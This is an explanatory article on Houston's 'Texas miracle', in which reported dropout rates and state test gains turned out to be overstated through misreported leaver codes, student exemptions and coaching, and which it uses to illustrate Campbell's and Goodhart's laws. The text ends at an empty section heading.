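# The Houston "Texas miracle" and Campbell's law

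## Houston's reported success and the system that rewarded it

The "Texas miracle" refers to the rapid rise in test scores and fall in dropout rates that Texas schools, especially Houston's, reported in the 1990s and early 2000s. The Houston Independent School District (HISD) was the largest in the state, with about 210,000 students, most of them poor and nearly nine in ten Hispanic or African American. George W. Bush, then governor of Texas, campaigned for president in 2000 on the state's record, and Houston's superintendent, Rod Paige, became his secretary of education. In 2003 journalists and state auditors showed that Houston's dropout figures were unreliable and that its test gains overstated what students had learned.

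Both figures were proxies, measurable quantities that people use in place of the goal they care about, as a school district might use a pass rate in place of learning. Campbell's law, which the American psychologist Donald Campbell set out in 1976, holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more they will corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it monitors. The British economist Charles Goodhart formulated a similar law in 1975 about monetary policy. In its usual modern wording, Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target.

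### What Houston reported

The state test was the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS), which students took in grades 3 to 8 and again in grade 10. The share of Houston's students who passed all their TAAS tests rose from 44 per cent in 1994 to 82 per cent in 2002. The share for Texas as a whole rose from 56 to 85 per cent, so Houston narrowed its gap with the state from 12 percentage points to 3. These are state figures, which McAdams and Breier (2003) reproduce in *It Takes a City*, a case study of the district's reforms. Donald McAdams sat on the Houston school board until the end of 2001 and supported those reforms, which is a reason for some caution about the case study's account but not about the figures. Houston's pass rate fell only once, from 70 to 64 per cent in 1999, after the board had cut back the exemptions that let schools keep some students out of the test.

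The gains were largest among the students that city schools had served worst. The pass rate of Houston's African American students in grade 10 mathematics rose from 39.8 to 87.6 per cent, and the gap between them and white students shrank from 37 percentage points to 9.

A district that starts with low scores has more room to improve, so comparing Houston with other cities is fairer than comparing it with the whole state. In *Taking Measure*, published in Education Next, Jane Hannaway and Shannon McKay of the Urban Institute, a Washington research organisation, compared Houston with the five other large urban districts in Texas. Between 1994 and 2000, Houston improved more in reading and mathematics than all of them except San Antonio. They concluded that Houston was "clearly doing something right". But all six districts used the same test under the same rating system, so the comparison could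 only show that Houston was better than most at raising TAAS scores.

The dropout figures looked at least as good. The official measure was the annual dropout rate, the number of students counted as dropouts in one year divided by the number enrolled in grades 7 to 12 that year. This rate is always much lower than the share of an entering class that fails to graduate, because it covers one year's losses instead of six. According to the Houston Independent School District's *HISD Digest of Education Statistics*, the rate was 6.3 per cent in 1992–93 and 1.5 per cent in 2000–01. It had dropped to 2.8 per cent in 1996–97, risen to 3.9 per cent two years later, and stood at 3.2 per cent in 1999–2000 before falling by more than half in a single year.

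### How two numbers became a rating

The Texas Education Agency (TEA), which collects school data for the state, gave every school and district a public accountability rating. Schools were rated Exemplary, Recognized, Acceptable or Low-performing; for districts, the last two ratings were called Academically Acceptable and Academically Unacceptable. Through 2000, the ratings depended on TAAS pass rates, the annual dropout rate and attendance. In 2001, TEA dropped attendance, leaving only pass rates and the dropout rate.

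The thresholds appear in the Texas Education Agency's *Accountability Indicators and Standards 1994 to 2002*. To earn a grade, a school had to both reach the pass rate and stay at or below the dropout ceiling.

| Rating | Lowest TAAS pass rate, 1994 | Lowest TAAS pass rate, 2002 | Highest dropout rate, 1995–2000 | Highest dropout rate, 2001 | Highest dropout rate, 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
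| Exemplary | 90% | 90% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Recognized | 65% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| Acceptable | 25% | 55% | 6.0% | 5.5% | 5.0% |

The ceilings for Exemplary and Recognized already applied in 1994, and the ceiling for Acceptable was added in 1995. The requirements for a middling grade therefore rose on both measures, while those for the top grade did not change.

TEA looked separately at the results of African American, Hispanic, white and economically disadvantaged students, as well as at those of all students together, and the worst single result generally set the school's grade. The Houston Independent School District's staff brief *2002 Texas Education Agency Accountability System* (2002) counts twenty-one such results for that year: five each for reading, writing, mathematics and dropouts, and one for social studies. A school where 95 per cent of students passed everything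 could still miss Exemplary because 1.2 per cent of its Hispanic students had dropped out. The system was meant to stop schools from hiding one group's weak results behind another's strong ones, but it also allowed a handful of students to decide the grade of a large school.

In 2002, a high school with 2,000 students had to report no more than 20 dropouts to be rated Exemplary, 50 to be rated Recognized and 100 to be rated Acceptable. The dropout rate counted only if a school reported at least ten dropouts, presumably so that one or two departures would not ruin a small school's rating.

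An outside contractor, National Computer Systems, supplied the TAAS results to the Texas Education Agency (TEA). The dropout data came from the districts themselves, as TEA's *Secondary School Completion and Dropouts in Texas Public Schools 2000-01* (2002) explains. For each student who had left, the district submitted a leaver code giving the reason, and the code determined whether the student counted as a dropout. *True dropout rate*, a newspaper column, noted that people far from campus wrote and graded the tests, whereas the dropout rates were "flexible". A school could change its dropout rate just by changing leaver codes, while changing its pass rate required changing who took the test, for instance through exemptions, or how students answered.

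### Jobs and bonuses

The state attached fairly mild consequences to the ratings, and the stronger incentives came from the district. High ratings brought some money and relief from regulation, and Hannaway and McKay note that the state could take over a school that stayed at the bottom for two years or more. But Galley (2003) reported in *Houston Faces Questions On Dropout Data* that when auditors proposed in 2003 to lower the ratings of Houston and 16 of its schools, a TEA spokeswoman said the change would have no financial consequences.

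Paige had been dean of education at Texas Southern University and a member of the Houston school board before the board made him superintendent in 1994. Two years later, voters rejected a $390 million bond for school buildings, and a state review of the district's management made 228 cost-saving recommendations. Paige responded in October 1996 with a reform plan whose first principle was accountability, by which he meant public measures of performance tied to pay. The plan also handed business services to private contractors, let students choose schools and gave principals more control over budgets and staff.

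In exchange for that control, principals lost job security when Paige ended their tenure. They worked under one-year contracts, according to CBS News' *The 'Texas Miracle'*, and the New York Times columnist Michael Winerip wrote that the district could dismiss them "without cause" and without a hearing. Both accounts date from after the scandal, when critics had reason to stress the pressure on principals. But *Boosters Call Houston's Chief 'A Good Thing, and We Know It'* (Johnston, 2000), an admiring profile from before the scandal, confirms that principals served at Paige's pleasure, under contracts linked to performance. In return, their base pay had risen from $45,000 to $52,000. One elementary school principal told Johnston that the contract had made her look at results, for the children's sake and her own. The head of the administrators' association was less happy with Paige's wish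 to see every school rated highly, and compared it to saying that every child would score 100 per cent on a test.

The district introduced cash awards in two stages. From 1997 it paid awards to eligible staff at any school that the state rated Exemplary or Recognized, or that made outstanding progress on HISD's own rating system. The state ratings carried little money on their own. HISD's system gave staff another reason to watch the same numbers, because it graded schools on TAAS performance and on progress, and the progress grade for secondary schools included changes in the dropout rate, according to the Houston Independent School District's *Academic Performance*.

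In 2001, principals became eligible for individual bonuses of up to $5,000, and area superintendents, who each oversaw a group of schools, for up to $20,000. CBS News dates the $5,000 bonuses to Paige's time, but McAdams and Breier, whose account is more specific, date the programme to his successor, Kaye Stripling. Gehring (2003), in *Principals at Center of Press For Results*, wrote that area superintendents could earn "up to $15,000 more", which agrees with the $20,000 figure if it means on top of the principals' $5,000.

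High school principals earned $86,000 on average, by Gehring's figures, so the largest bonus was worth about 6 per cent of a year's pay. Losing the job was a far bigger threat. Still, the timing suggests that the bonuses may have mattered. Districts had to file their leaver codes for 2000–01 in December 2001, the year the bonuses began, and TEA would judge schools on those codes against its tightest dropout ceilings yet. That year Houston's dropout rate fell from 3.2 to 1.5 per cent. Houston's incentives cannot explain the whole drop, because the number of dropouts across Texas fell by a quarter in the same year, in districts that had no such bonuses but faced the same tighter state ceilings.

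### From Houston to Washington

Houston's fame rested on the trend in its results, not on its rating, which was Academically Acceptable, the third of four grades, when the auditors arrived in 2003. Bush made that trend national news. As a candidate, he argued that the Texas system of holding schools responsible had greatly improved pass rates and narrowed the gap between white and minority children, according to The New York Times (2003). On December 29, 2000, he nominated Paige as secretary of education, calling for "an educator who had proven that urban schools can be excellent schools" (The American Presidency Project, *The President-Elect's News Conference Announcing the Nominations of Rod Paige*, 2000). Paige held the post until January 2005.

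The No Child Left Behind Act, which Bush signed in January 2002, gave public schools twelve years to bring virtually all children to proficiency. Gewertz (2003), in *Despite Disputed Data, Houston Backers Say District Merited Prize*, wrote that the law's accountability provisions partly followed the example of Texas, whose rating system was created by the state, not Houston. CBS News therefore slightly overstated Houston's role when it called the city the model for the law. Houston served as proof that such a system could work in a large, poor city, which is also why the later scandal centred on it. Jay Greene of the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank that had estimated graduation rates across the country, told Education Week (2003) that dropout figures were misreported nationwide, but Houston drew attention because the president had cited it and the education secretary had run its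 schools.

In October 2002 Houston won the first Broad Prize for Urban Education, which the businessman Eli Broad's foundation gave for improvement in city schools. Of the $1 million in prize money, $500,000 paid for scholarships for Houston students and the rest went to four finalists. Benton reported in *Houston hailed as nation’s best urban school district* that Paige stood alongside the district's officials at the ceremony in Washington.

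The judges did not use the 1.5 per cent figure, because dropout definitions varied too much between states. The analysts relied instead on the Manhattan Institute's estimate of the share of eighth-graders who went on to graduate. For Houston that was 52 per cent, which put the district 43rd among the nation's 50 largest. The jury still gave Houston the prize, based on test scores, the progress of poor and minority students, college entrance results and other measures. Defenders of the award told Gewertz that this showed it was sound whatever had happened to the dropout records. That is a fair reply about the dropout figure, but the prize still depended heavily on test results, including those from the state test. Jeff Shadwick, a member of Houston's school board, said that he and his colleagues had long told the community that the dropout rate was "complete baloney".

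None of this had yet damaged the district's reputation. In January 2003 Stripling told an audience of more than 2,000 that she led the best urban school district in the country.

The following month KHOU, a Houston television station, reported that Sharpstown High School had changed its records to show no dropouts. Robert Kimball, an assistant principal, had contacted the station. A state audit of 16 schools followed, and its findings were public by July 9. Two days later the New York Times ran its first article on the affair, Schemo's *Questions on Data Cloud Luster of Houston Schools* (2003). In August TEA decided to place the district under special investigation rather than lower its rating, according to Galley's *Houston Escapes Lowered Rating Over Dropout Errors* (2003). In December the Times compared Houston's TAAS gains with its results on the Stanford Achievement Test, a national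 test with lower stakes.

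## How schools reported almost no dropouts

Jerroll Tyler was a sophomore at Sharpstown High School, where the scandal began. When he turned 18, the school gave him an attendance contract that would end his enrollment if he missed more than two days, and he broke it within a week. When he returned months later to take a state mathematics exam, a dean told him he was no longer a student there. According to Schemo, Sharpstown told the state that he had transferred to Southwest High, a charter school he had never visited, and did not report him as a dropout.

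### From leaver code to dropout rate

From 1997–98, Texas districts had to account for everyone who had attended grades 7 to 12 the year before. Students who came back in the fall appeared in the enrolment records. For each of the others, the district filed a leaver record with up to three of 43 codes, which classed the student as a graduate, a dropout or an "other leaver". Other leavers included students who were home schooled, moved to another state, entered a programme leading to the GED (a high-school equivalency exam), or transferred as Sharpstown reported Tyler had.

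The Texas Education Agency (TEA) then searched its own files. It removed leavers who had enrolled in another Texas public school, graduated or earned a GED, along with dropouts it had already counted in an earlier year. It calculated the annual dropout rate from the dropouts who remained. The search could only remove students from the dropout count. If a school reported that a student had transferred and TEA found no trace of the student in any other school, the student remained an "other leaver" rather than a dropout.

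In 2000–01, districts across the state reported 23,163 dropouts. TEA removed 5,600 of these records, which left 17,563 dropouts among 1,818,940 students, or 1.0 per cent. Other leavers outnumbered dropouts by more than six to one.

| Reason recorded for other leavers, Texas, 2000–01 | Students |
|---|---|
| Said they would enrol in another state | 30,029 |
| Said they would enrol in another Texas public school | 22,213 |
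| Alternative programme, such as GED preparation | 14,410 |
| Home schooling | 11,062 |
| Return to home country | 10,783 |
| Said they would enrol in a Texas private school | 5,613 |
| Documented enrolment in another state | 5,118 |
| Documented enrolment in another Texas public school | 3,621 |
| All other reasons | 10,137 |
| Total | 112,986 |

Many of these students were plainly not dropouts, including 753 who had died. *Houston Case Offers Lesson on Dropouts* (Archer, 2003) reports that Criss Cloudt, the TEA official in charge of accountability, defended the exempt categories. She said that without them, schools near the Mexican border would suffer for having many families who came and went. But 57,855 students, just over half the total, were on the list only because they or their parents had said they would enrol somewhere else. A withdrawal form with a parent's signature was normally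 enough, and the district did not have to find out whether the student ever arrived.

TEA could check one such claim, that a student had left for another public school district in Texas. Districts reported this for 164,459 students, and TEA could not find 26,552 of them in any other district. That was about 50 percent more than the state's official number of dropouts. Some had probably enrolled under a misspelt name or gone to a private school, and others had probably quit school. If one in six of the other leavers had quit school, the true number of dropouts would have been more than double the official one.

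TEA's main safeguard addressed missing records rather than wrong codes. From 2000, a district that filed no record for 1,000 students, or for 10 per cent of its students, could not receive a rating above Academically Acceptable. The number of students without a record fell from 67,281 in 1997–98 to 15,752 in 2000–01. Record-keeping improved, but the rule gave districts a reason to find a code for every student, whether or not the code was right. TEA did investigate districts with suspicious patterns of codes. But the office that checked the paperwork had four people for some 1,650 high schools, Archer reported, and TEA did not compare a school's dropout rate with the rates of similar schools.

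### Sharpstown High School

Sharpstown had about 1,650 students, most of them poor. It could have reported about 16 dropouts and stayed within the limit for an Exemplary rating, but it reported none. By Schemo's count, 463 students left that year.

Robert Kimball, the whistleblower, discovered the problem by accident. In the fall of 2002 he asked an employee to contact about 30 students who he thought had failed to turn up for the new school year. They had left the year before, and most had dropped out. In November he wrote to the principal, Carol Wichmann: "We go from 1,000 Freshman to less than 300 Seniors with no dropouts," and added, "Amazing!" A district official also questioned the figure, but the school stood by it. Kimball then went to KHOU, and Wichmann told the station that the school had no dropouts.

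Sharpstown's report of zero dropouts covered 2001–02, the year given in both *After the Whistle* (Jesness, 2004) and *Blowing the Whistle on The Texas Miracle* (Capellaro). That year fits the reporting schedule, since schools reported each fall on students who had left during the previous school year. The state audit that followed the broadcast examined records from 2000–01, so it did not check Sharpstown's figure. The evidence against that figure came from the district's own investigation, which found that someone had altered the records of 30 departing students.

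At an earlier school, Kimball had written 15 letters to his superiors alleging mismanagement, and he later sued the district. But the altered records support the central charge, so it does not depend on his word. His comparison of freshmen with seniors is weaker evidence, because a ninth grade of 1,000 would have included students repeating the year, and some students who left had moved to other schools.

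Nobody established who ordered the change. The school blamed its computer technician, who said that senior administrators had told him to change the codes and that he had restored the correct ones the next morning. The district hired a law firm, Rusty Hardin & Associates, which concluded that the larger problem was a "complete breakdown in the chain of command". The firm found that administrators had doubted the figure of zero dropouts but had only asked one clerk, repeatedly, whether the paperwork supported it. That paperwork included a handwritten note reading "Dad thinks she will get a GED". Stripling, the superintendent, said that the firm had found no specific directive to report low numbers, but a climate at the school that tolerated unrealistic ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Disciplined in Dropout Scandal*.

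Like Sharpstown, Westside High, with 2,308 students, and Wheatley High, with 731, reported no dropouts, Winerip wrote in *Houston's 'Zero Dropout' Miracle*. Across Texas, Archer's newspaper, Education Week, found 108 high schools where at least 70 per cent of students were at risk of academic failure, and about half of them reported a dropout rate of 1 per cent or less. The Texas Education Agency's *Secondary School Completion and Dropouts in Texas Public Schools 2001-02* (2003) gave a statewide rate of 0.9 per cent for 2001–02, and this low average made a zero look less strange than it should have.

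### The state audit

After KHOU's report, Rick Noriega, a state representative from Houston who had once run a dropout prevention programme, asked TEA to investigate. Its auditors chose 12 high schools and four middle schools that had reported especially low dropout rates, and reviewed the files of 5,458 students who had left in 2000–01. Galley reported that they found either the wrong leaver code or too little evidence for the code in 2,999 files, or 55 per cent. The auditors changed the code in all these files to show that the student had dropped out.

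In many of the faulty files, the only evidence that a student intended to take the GED was a statement by someone at the school. One auditor, L. T. Bailey, objected in an email that if officials could declare a student's intentions, "they could state anything they please".

The audit did not prove that there were 2,999 more dropouts. The auditors checked paperwork and did not trace students, so a student with no signed form on file might have moved to another state and graduated there. TEA had itself argued in 2002 against counting untraced transfers as dropouts, because nobody knew what had happened to them. Counting undocumented departures as dropouts makes sense as a penalty for bad records, but not as a way to estimate how many students dropped out. The audit could also have missed some dropouts, because a file with a properly signed statement of intent passed even if the student never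 enrolled anywhere.

TEA picked the 16 schools because their dropout rates looked too low, and Houston had 306 schools in all, so the 55 per cent is not an error rate for the whole district. Still, if all 2,999 students had dropped out, these 16 schools alone would have raised the official number of dropouts in Texas by 17 per cent.

Stripling blamed the state for some of the errors. She said the auditors had given the district one working day to gather the records, and TEA had changed its rules for tracking students during 2000–01. A TEA spokeswoman agreed that other districts had struggled with the change, and TEA first published detailed documentation rules for each code in its manual for 2001–02. The district also pointed to a private audit of its 2001–02 records, in which the auditors had disputed only half as many. These are reasonable explanations for incomplete files, but not for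 schools recording intentions that students had never expressed.

Accounts of the audit differ on how many schools were at fault. TEA audited 16 schools. Its preliminary report proposed lowering the ratings of all 16, according to Galley, or 14, according to Schemo. Galley and Archer both write that the state lowered the ratings of 15 schools in August 2003. Archer adds that the auditors had found fault with all but one of the 16. Winerip gives 14 for the August decision, probably leaving out Sharpstown, since Archer counts Sharpstown and 14 others.

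### Fraud, pressure or poor records

Investigators alleged deliberate falsification only at Sharpstown. At the other 14 schools they found bad record-keeping, and the district described the problem the same way. Ron Rowell, who oversaw the audit, spoke of "very sloppy documentation", and Cloudt said that she rarely saw districts misreport on purpose. But honest clerks would sometimes record transfers as dropouts, as well as dropouts as transfers. The auditors' total covers only corrections that added dropouts, so it cannot show whether schools made both kinds of mistake.

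Kimball believed that the pressure came from above. He told Winerip that principals went into meetings with the superintendent "really, really scared", and that when they could not trace a student, the solution was to "make it up". A memorandum from the fall of 2002 offers some support. In it, a deputy superintendent, Margaret Stroud, told principals to make sure that they had no students under code 99, "whereabouts unknown", because too many could bring on a state audit. Without that code, a school could report honestly only if it found every missing student, and Kimball said that Sharpstown shared one truant officer with several other schools.

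Terry Abbott, the district's spokesman, agreed that both Stripling and Paige had pressed principals to meet their goals. He said that principals thrived on the pressure, and that schools had enough money to track students if they chose to spend it that way. Noriega described a practice subtler than forgery, in which clerks asked students leading questions such as "You're transferring to another school, aren't you?" The resulting code might come with a signature and satisfy an auditor, and everyone involved could deny having lied.

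Paige, by then secretary of education, conceded in July 2003 that there "probably was" a dropout problem in Houston. He told Schemo (2003), in *Education Secretary Defends School System He Once Led*, that he had stopped running the district in December 2000 and could not know the details. The dates partly support him, since many of the students in the audited files left after he did, and the district submitted their codes a year after his departure. But he had introduced the one-year contracts behind the pressure that Kimball described. FairTest's *Houston Rapped for Hiding Dropouts* quotes Noriega as blaming "systemic pressure at the highest level". Paige concluded instead that any accountability system needs good monitoring of its data.

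According to McAdams and Breier, the board member Laurie Bricker was already worried in January 2003, before the broadcast, about the district's inability to track dropouts and about talk of falsified reports at one high school. Some supporters of the Texas miracle stopped defending the dropout figures. McAdams told Schemo that the miracle had been about elementary schools, not high schools.

### How many students graduated

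If 1.5 per cent of students dropped out every year, a class would lose about 9 per cent of its members over the six years from grade 7 to grade 12 (1 − 0.985⁶ ≈ 0.087). The Manhattan Institute estimated that 52 per cent of eighth-graders graduated, which implies a loss of 48 per cent.

Some of the missing students had not dropped out but had moved to other districts or private schools, or had repeated a year and were still in school when their classmates graduated. Newcomers make the loss look smaller, because they can graduate without having been in the original class. Repeaters distort the comparison more when it starts in ninth grade, because students who repeat that grade are counted in it two years running. Across Texas, enrolment in the class of 2001 fell by 36.7 per cent between ninth and twelfth grade, while TEA's four-year dropout rate for that class was 6.2 per cent. The true rate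 was presumably between the two.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by following individual students. McNeil, Coppola and colleagues (2008) did this in *Avoidable Losses*, using seven years of records from a large Texas district they call "Brazos City". Its size, its dates and its contracts for principals all match Houston's. They followed 13,651 students who were in the district's eighth grade in 1996–97 and in ninth grade the next year. Five years after these students entered high school, the district had coded 4,458 of them, or 33 per cent, as graduates. A second method, which counted students who had reached their senior year and passed the state exit test, gave 30 per cent. The district's official graduation rate for 2002 was 75 per cent.

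The University of Texas at Austin announced the 33 per cent as the overall graduation rate, but it is better treated as a minimum, because the calculation does not separate students who dropped out from those who moved away and may have graduated elsewhere. A true rate of 52 per cent would require about 5,100 of the 13,651 students to have left for other schools, which is plausible in a poor city where families often move. A rate of 75 per cent would require about 7,700 to have left, more than half the class, so the official rate is hard to believe even on generous assumptions.

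McNeil and colleagues also describe a high school, under the pseudonym "Edgeview", where 40 per cent of students withdrew in 2000–01 but the school reported no dropouts. They argue that the rating system drove students out, partly by encouraging schools to hold weak students back in ninth grade. This is a stronger claim than saying schools hid their dropouts, and the graduation figures alone cannot establish it.

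In *As good as advertised?*, Vasquez Heilig (2011) followed more than 45,000 high school students and named Houston as the district. He found that it had severely under-reported students who left, and that most of its high school students did not advance to graduation. Because he co-wrote the 2008 paper with three others and did its cohort analysis, the 2011 study is not independent confirmation.

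The district's estimate eventually moved much closer to those of its critics. According to Kimball, Stripling said in her 2004 annual address that the dropout rate was 30 to 40 per cent. Kimball told Capellaro that the district had cancelled its GED programmes because the official rate of 1.5 per cent made dropouts seem a minor issue. Renato de los Santos, who ran a Latino education centre in Dallas, told Jesness that charities had struggled to win grants for dropout prevention for the same reason.

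### Penalties and later changes

Besides lowering the 15 schools' ratings, TEA sent a monitor to oversee the district's data and required the district to replace Sharpstown's leadership. The district docked two weeks' pay from Wichmann, who had retired, and suspended the computer technician without pay for two weeks. It reprimanded three assistant principals and an area superintendent. It also began tying administrators' bonuses to the accuracy of their data.

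Kimball fared worse than most of the people he had accused. The district put him in a windowless room with no duties for four months, then sent him to a primary school that had little need for him. He sued under whistleblower law and settled in June 2004, agreeing to resign for $90,000. Prosecutors charged a Sharpstown computer specialist with tampering with documents, but the case was dismissed, as Mellon (2010) reported in the Houston Chronicle.

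Texas was slow to change the way it counted dropouts. In 2003 Noriega proposed counting every missing student as a dropout unless the student had died, graduated or transferred to another district, but the legislature rejected this. That year it also repealed a requirement for outside audits of dropout data, after districts complained of the burden. TEA did plan to rate schools on completion rates instead, and to adopt the national definition of a dropout, which does not exempt students in GED programmes. According to a post linked from Vasquez Heilig's website, the number of dropouts tripled among Latino students and quadrupled among African Americans after the state adopted that definition in 2005. The increase almost certainly reflects the new definition rather than a sudden rise in the number of students leaving school.

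Suspicions continued after the new rules. In 2010 Houston's superintendent, Terry Grier, said that employees connected with Kashmere High School and Key Middle School had forged letters to make it appear that dropouts had enrolled in other districts. He told the Houston Press that an employee would fabricate a request for a student's records, put it in the file and list the student as a transfer. Such forgeries would have supplied the kind of documents that auditors had faulted schools for lacking in 2003. In February 2012 a grand jury indicted two former administrators for tampering with government records, according to Education Week's *Ex-Officials Indicted in Dropout-Data Case* (2012).

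## How state test scores rose faster than learning

Houston's TAAS pass rate nearly doubled between 1994 and 2002. Results on other tests confirm that students learned more in that time, but they also suggest score inflation, meaning that TAAS scores rose more than learning did. Schools can inflate scores by exempting weak students, holding them back before the grade whose scores count, coaching students for one test, or cheating.

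### Exempting students

Suppose that 60 of a school's 100 students would pass the state test. The school exempts 20 students, 18 of whom would have failed. Then 58 of the remaining 80 pass, and the pass rate rises from 60 to 72.5 per cent even though no student has learned more.

Some Houston schools exempted 60 to 70 per cent of their students from testing, according to McAdams and Breier. Principals across Texas used the same loophole, mostly for students in bilingual education. Houston's school board closed it in the spring of 1998. "Every child who can hold a pencil will be tested," said Paige. Its schools could still exempt only severely disabled students and children who spoke no English and had been in the country for less than a year.

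The next year, Houston's pass rate fell from 70 to 64 per cent, its only fall, while the Texas rate stayed at 78. The drop was mainly in the lower grades.

| Grade | Reading, 1998 | Reading, 1999 | Mathematics, 1998 | Mathematics, 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 85.4% | 78.8% | 77.5% | 66.9% |
| 4 | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.2% | 75.4% |
| 5 | 88.9% | 76.9% | 88.8% | 81.7% |
| 6 | 75.1% | 71.3% | 75.8% | 72.1% |
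| 7 | 75.2% | 72.2% | 71.8% | 71.9% |
| 8 | 76.1% | 79.1% | 72.7% | 75.1% |
| 10 | 81.5% | 82.8% | 69.6% | 76.0% |

This is the pattern to expect if exemptions had been raising scores, because bilingual classes are most common in elementary schools. The test was much the same in both years and the main change was in who took it, so the 1999 drop is the clearest evidence of score inflation in the case.

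The board deserves credit for tightening the exemption rule, even though doing so made its own district look worse. Under the stricter rule, the pass rate was back at 70 per cent by 2000 and reached 82 per cent by 2002, so looser exemptions cannot explain the later rise.

The rule only partly fixed the problem, though. In 2008 Julian Vasquez Heilig and Linda Darling-Hammond published a study of some 270,000 student records from "Brazos City", the district that McNeil and colleagues also described. *Examining the Myth of Accountability, High-Stakes Testing, and the Achievement Gap* (Vasquez Heilig, Brewer and Pedraza, 2018) cites the study in a passage about Houston's high schools, which is further evidence that the district is Houston. Exemptions there fell from 16.5 per cent of students in 1995–96 to 2.5 per cent in 2001–02. But over the same period the share of students whose scores were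 missing rose from 2 to 9 per cent, and more students took the test in Spanish. As a result, the share with a score on the English TAAS rose only from 72 to 78 per cent. Students without an English score did markedly worse on the Stanford test than those with one.

### Coaching and the Stanford test

Texas published the TAAS questions after each round of testing, and the next year's questions were very similar. Practicing on old tests could therefore raise students' scores without making them much better at reading or mathematics. Teachers could also skip whatever the state did not test. One Houston mother told the New York Times that she had tutored her ten-year-old in spelling because it wasn't on the state exam and the teacher never got to it.

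Not all test preparation is harmful. Carnoy, Loeb and Smith (2000) observed in *Do Higher State Test Scores in Texas Make for Better High School Outcomes?* that Texas schools spent most of their preparation time on the tested material rather than on test-taking tricks. If weak students had previously learned little of that material, teaching to the test could be an improvement.

One way to separate coaching from learning is to look at another test of the same subject, for which teachers have less reason to coach. Because the two tests use different scales, researchers convert the gains into effect sizes:

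effect size = (later average − earlier average) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely students' scores are spread. If the average rises from 50 to 54 on a test with a standard deviation of 20, the effect size is 0.2.

The New York Times made this comparison in *Gains in Houston Schools* (2003), using scores from more than 75,000 students who took TAAS and the Stanford test between 1999 and 2002. It left out students in special education and asked outside testing experts to review the results. The average gain on the Stanford test was about a third of the gain on TAAS. *Bad-Mouthing Texas*, by Jay Greene of the Manhattan Institute, who defended the Texas reforms, put the Stanford gain at about 0.2 standard deviations, which implies a TAAS gain of about 0.6. The period began after the board had tightened exemptions, so the old loophole cannot explain the difference.

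Average Stanford reading scores fell in grades 9 to 11, while tenth-graders' TAAS reading scores rose sharply. The TAAS pass mark was also very low. In tenth-grade reading it corresponded to the 5th percentile on the Stanford test, so about 95 per cent of tenth-graders nationally would have done better than a student who only just passed.

The gap between Black and white students, which had nearly closed on TAAS, was still wide on the Stanford test. In 1999 the average white student ranked 36 percentile points above the average Black student, and in 2002 the difference was 34 points.

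Arithmetic explains part of this contrast. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves whose averages are one standard deviation apart, and half of the lower group passes. About 84 per cent of the higher group would pass, a gap of 34 points. If both groups improve by one standard deviation, their pass rates become 84 and 98 per cent, and the gap shrinks to 14 points even though the averages are as far apart as before. On an easy test, a shrinking gap in pass rates is therefore weak evidence that the lower group is catching up.

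Paige replied twelve days later in a speech, *Under the Microscope* (2003). He said that TAAS tested what Texas told its schools to teach, while the Stanford test was designed for national comparisons, and that comparing them was like comparing "bull riding and sheep herding". He also pointed out that both tests showed gains. Edward Haertel, an education professor at Stanford University (which has no connection with the test), disagreed, telling the Times that the two tests "ought to be telling the same story".

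Paige had a point, because students should improve most on what their teachers teach. But the public had taken TAAS gains as a guide to how well students read in general, and they are a poor guide if the difference in content explains why TAAS scores rose three times as much. Paige's account also does not fit the high school reading scores, which did not rise on both tests.

Teachers also had some reason to prepare students for the Stanford test. From 1998–99 Houston used it, along with TAAS and classroom marks, to decide whether younger students moved up a grade, and in 2002 the district added it to its own school ratings. If teachers did prepare students for it, the Stanford gains were also a little inflated, and the Times's comparison understated the problem.

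Greene defended the size of the Stanford gain by noting that a widely praised Tennessee experiment with smaller classes had produced about the same improvement at far greater cost. This is a good argument that Houston's students really learned more, but a weaker one that Houston's methods were responsible, because Los Angeles students made similar gains on the Stanford test in elementary and middle school. More than half of the Houston students who took the Stanford mathematics test in both 1999 and 2002 kept the same national rank or fell to a lower one.

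### The national assessment

The best check on the state as a whole is the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test given to a sample of students, with no consequences for them or their schools. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000), published by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, compared Texas students' results on this test and on TAAS. Between 1994 and 1998, their fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.13 to 0.15 standard deviations on the national assessment and by 0.31 to 0.49 on TAAS. The Texas gain on the national assessment was about the same as the gain across the country.

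Texas fourth graders' mathematics scores on the national assessment rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, much more than scores in the country as a whole. TAAS gains were even larger, although the available data for the two tests did not cover exactly the same years. In eighth-grade mathematics, the state's gains on the national assessment were only slightly larger than the nation's.

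Klein and colleagues used average scores rather than pass rates, so an easy pass mark does not affect their results on racial gaps. They found that the gap between Black and white students narrowed substantially on TAAS but widened slightly on the national assessment. They thought schools with many poor and minority students might be doing more test preparation. Some strong students had also reached the top of the TAAS scale, which left them little room to improve.

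Klein and colleagues had become suspicious of TAAS after giving three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Schools that did well on one of these tests usually did well on the others, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. But a school's average on TAAS mathematics was almost unrelated to its average on the Stanford mathematics test, with a correlation of 0.02. Individual students' scores on the two tests were moderately correlated, at 0.46. Whatever raised one school's TAAS average above another's did not seem to carry over to other tests. Either coaching or cheating would produce this pattern. However, the 20 schools were all in one part of Texas, and the researchers declined to generalise from them.

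The paper appeared two weeks before the 2000 presidential election and seemed to contradict an earlier RAND study that had praised Texas, as Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* noted. The earlier study, by David Grissmer and colleagues, compared children from similar families across states and found that Texas ranked high on the national assessment. The two studies could both be right, because Texas schools could do well by that standard while TAAS exaggerated how fast they were improving.

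Houston was one of six city districts that volunteered for the national assessment in 2002, so it has its own results. Its fourth-graders scored at the national average in writing. In reading, fourth-graders in Houston and New York outscored those in the other four cities but fell short of the national average. Paige cited these results as proof of progress, but a single year's results cannot show whether students had improved. Houston also excluded more children with limited English than any of the other cities, which may have raised its scores.

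Later results for Texas were more favorable to the reforms. The share of Black fourth-graders who reached at least the "Basic" level in mathematics rose by 42 percentage points between 1992 and 2003, to the highest figure in the nation, according to Greene. Hispanic students gained 35 points, tied for the largest increase in any state. The gains in eighth grade were less impressive. The evidence for real learning is therefore strongest in elementary school mathematics and weakest in high school reading.

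### Holding students back

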